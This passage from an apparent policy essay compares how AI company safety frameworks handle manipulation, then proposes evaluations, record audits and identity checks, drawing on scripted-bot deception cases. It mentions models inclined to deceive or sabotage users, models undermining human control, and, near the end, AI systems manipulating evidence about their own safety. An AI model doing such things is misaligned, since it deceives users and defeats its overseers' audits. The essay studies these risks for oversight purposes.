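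OpenAI has meanwhile brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It sets levels for cyberattacks and weapons but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

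The evidence from scripted bots partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, because testing the software alone would have missed what the website contributed. But monitoring works only if the monitor can recognise deception, which is hard with romance scams. The OpenAI document's idea of severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, also leaves out most of what these bots did. The iSpoof frauds cost at least £100 million worldwide, roughly an eighth of that sum, across thousands of separate incidents.

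Anthropic also divides the subject between two documents. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None concerns manipulation of the public. Anthropic does assess harmful manipulation under the other document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, according to the company's summary of its commitments.

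All three companies treat deception by the model separately from misuse by people. Anthropic recommends that developers facing this risk produce evidence that their models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". OpenAI includes the ability to deceive in its levels for loss of control. Google has a lower warning level for models whose situational awareness and stealth mean that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The separation makes sense because evidence that people are easy to deceive is relevant to both risks, but only evidence about models can show whether a model is inclined to deceive them.

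None of these frameworks sets a threshold specifically for a company that deceives its own users for revenue, although that is the best-documented kind of deception by scripted bots. The omission is defensible in documents about catastrophes, and consumer-protection law covers much of the gap. But it makes the frameworks a poor guide to the deception an ordinary person is most likely to encounter.

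The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition of manipulation: influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This would include even Ashley Madison's "hi". The report finds many laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs, but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the lab or more effective than manipulation by humans. One suggested reason is that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. That is a serious obstacle for someone running fake political accounts, but it was much less of one for Ashley Madison or Sendit, whose users came looking for messages.

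### Testing people who do not expect a machine

An evaluation that tells participants to look for a machine removes the condition that mattered most in the old cases, so some tests should use people who have not been told that a machine may be present. This raises an ethical problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives as a reason realistic studies of manipulation are difficult. As a compromise, researchers could ask volunteers for permission to contact them deceptively at some point in the next six months, without saying how, and then explain everything afterwards. Volunteers might be more careful than usual in the first week, but few people could stay suspicious of every message for six months.

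Researchers should also measure both what people believe and what they do. The loan experiment recorded sales but not beliefs, so nobody can say how many buyers the bot fooled. A study that recorded only beliefs would miss that someone may doubt a caller and still type in the code. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design that covers both, in which researchers record each participant's attitude, randomly assign people to an AI that steers them or to a comparison without AI, and then measure the new attitude and elicit a behaviour. They also measure a model's efficacy, roughly how well its manipulation works, separately from its propensity, roughly how readily it attempts manipulation. Only the propensity measure could help with the question about self-directed deception that scripted bots leave open.

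Results should be reported per person contacted, because the choice of denominator can change them greatly. In the university experiment, 58% of the people who pressed 1 then entered digits, but they represented only 4.9% of the 3,000 numbers called. A security vendor would probably prefer to report the higher figure. Ideally, studies would publish the count at every stage, including how many people were contacted, answered, complied and said they had detected a machine. This would account for the people who left early, whom nearly all the old cases fail to count.

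### Records, audits and identity checks

Asking users to be more alert is easy but has a poor record, and labels have done little better. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still missed most of them. The report also concludes that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation.

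Records exposed far more deception than conversations did. Ashley Madison's database stored the date on which an engager had last contacted each man, so an auditor with access to it could have found the scheme in an afternoon, without judging whether any message sounded human. Regulators can also gather evidence by testing apps themselves. The test that exposed Sendit required only a link that nobody else had seen, and an agency could repeat it every few months on every similar app.

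The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which act on someone's behalf as well as talk. Identity checks work however well the agent writes. For example, a bank that calls a customer could show the request in its own app, so that the customer does not have to judge whether the voice is genuine.

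Few members of a dating site for married people would want to show a passport for such a check. An identity check also establishes who is responsible but not whether they are honest, and on Sendit, the company itself sent every fake message.

Ashley Madison's emails were convincing evidence because their writers never expected outsiders to read them. An AI model that helps run a company's research, however, may write many of the documents an auditor would later rely on. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research on that scale, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety. An audit of such a system would need at least some records that the system could not write or change.
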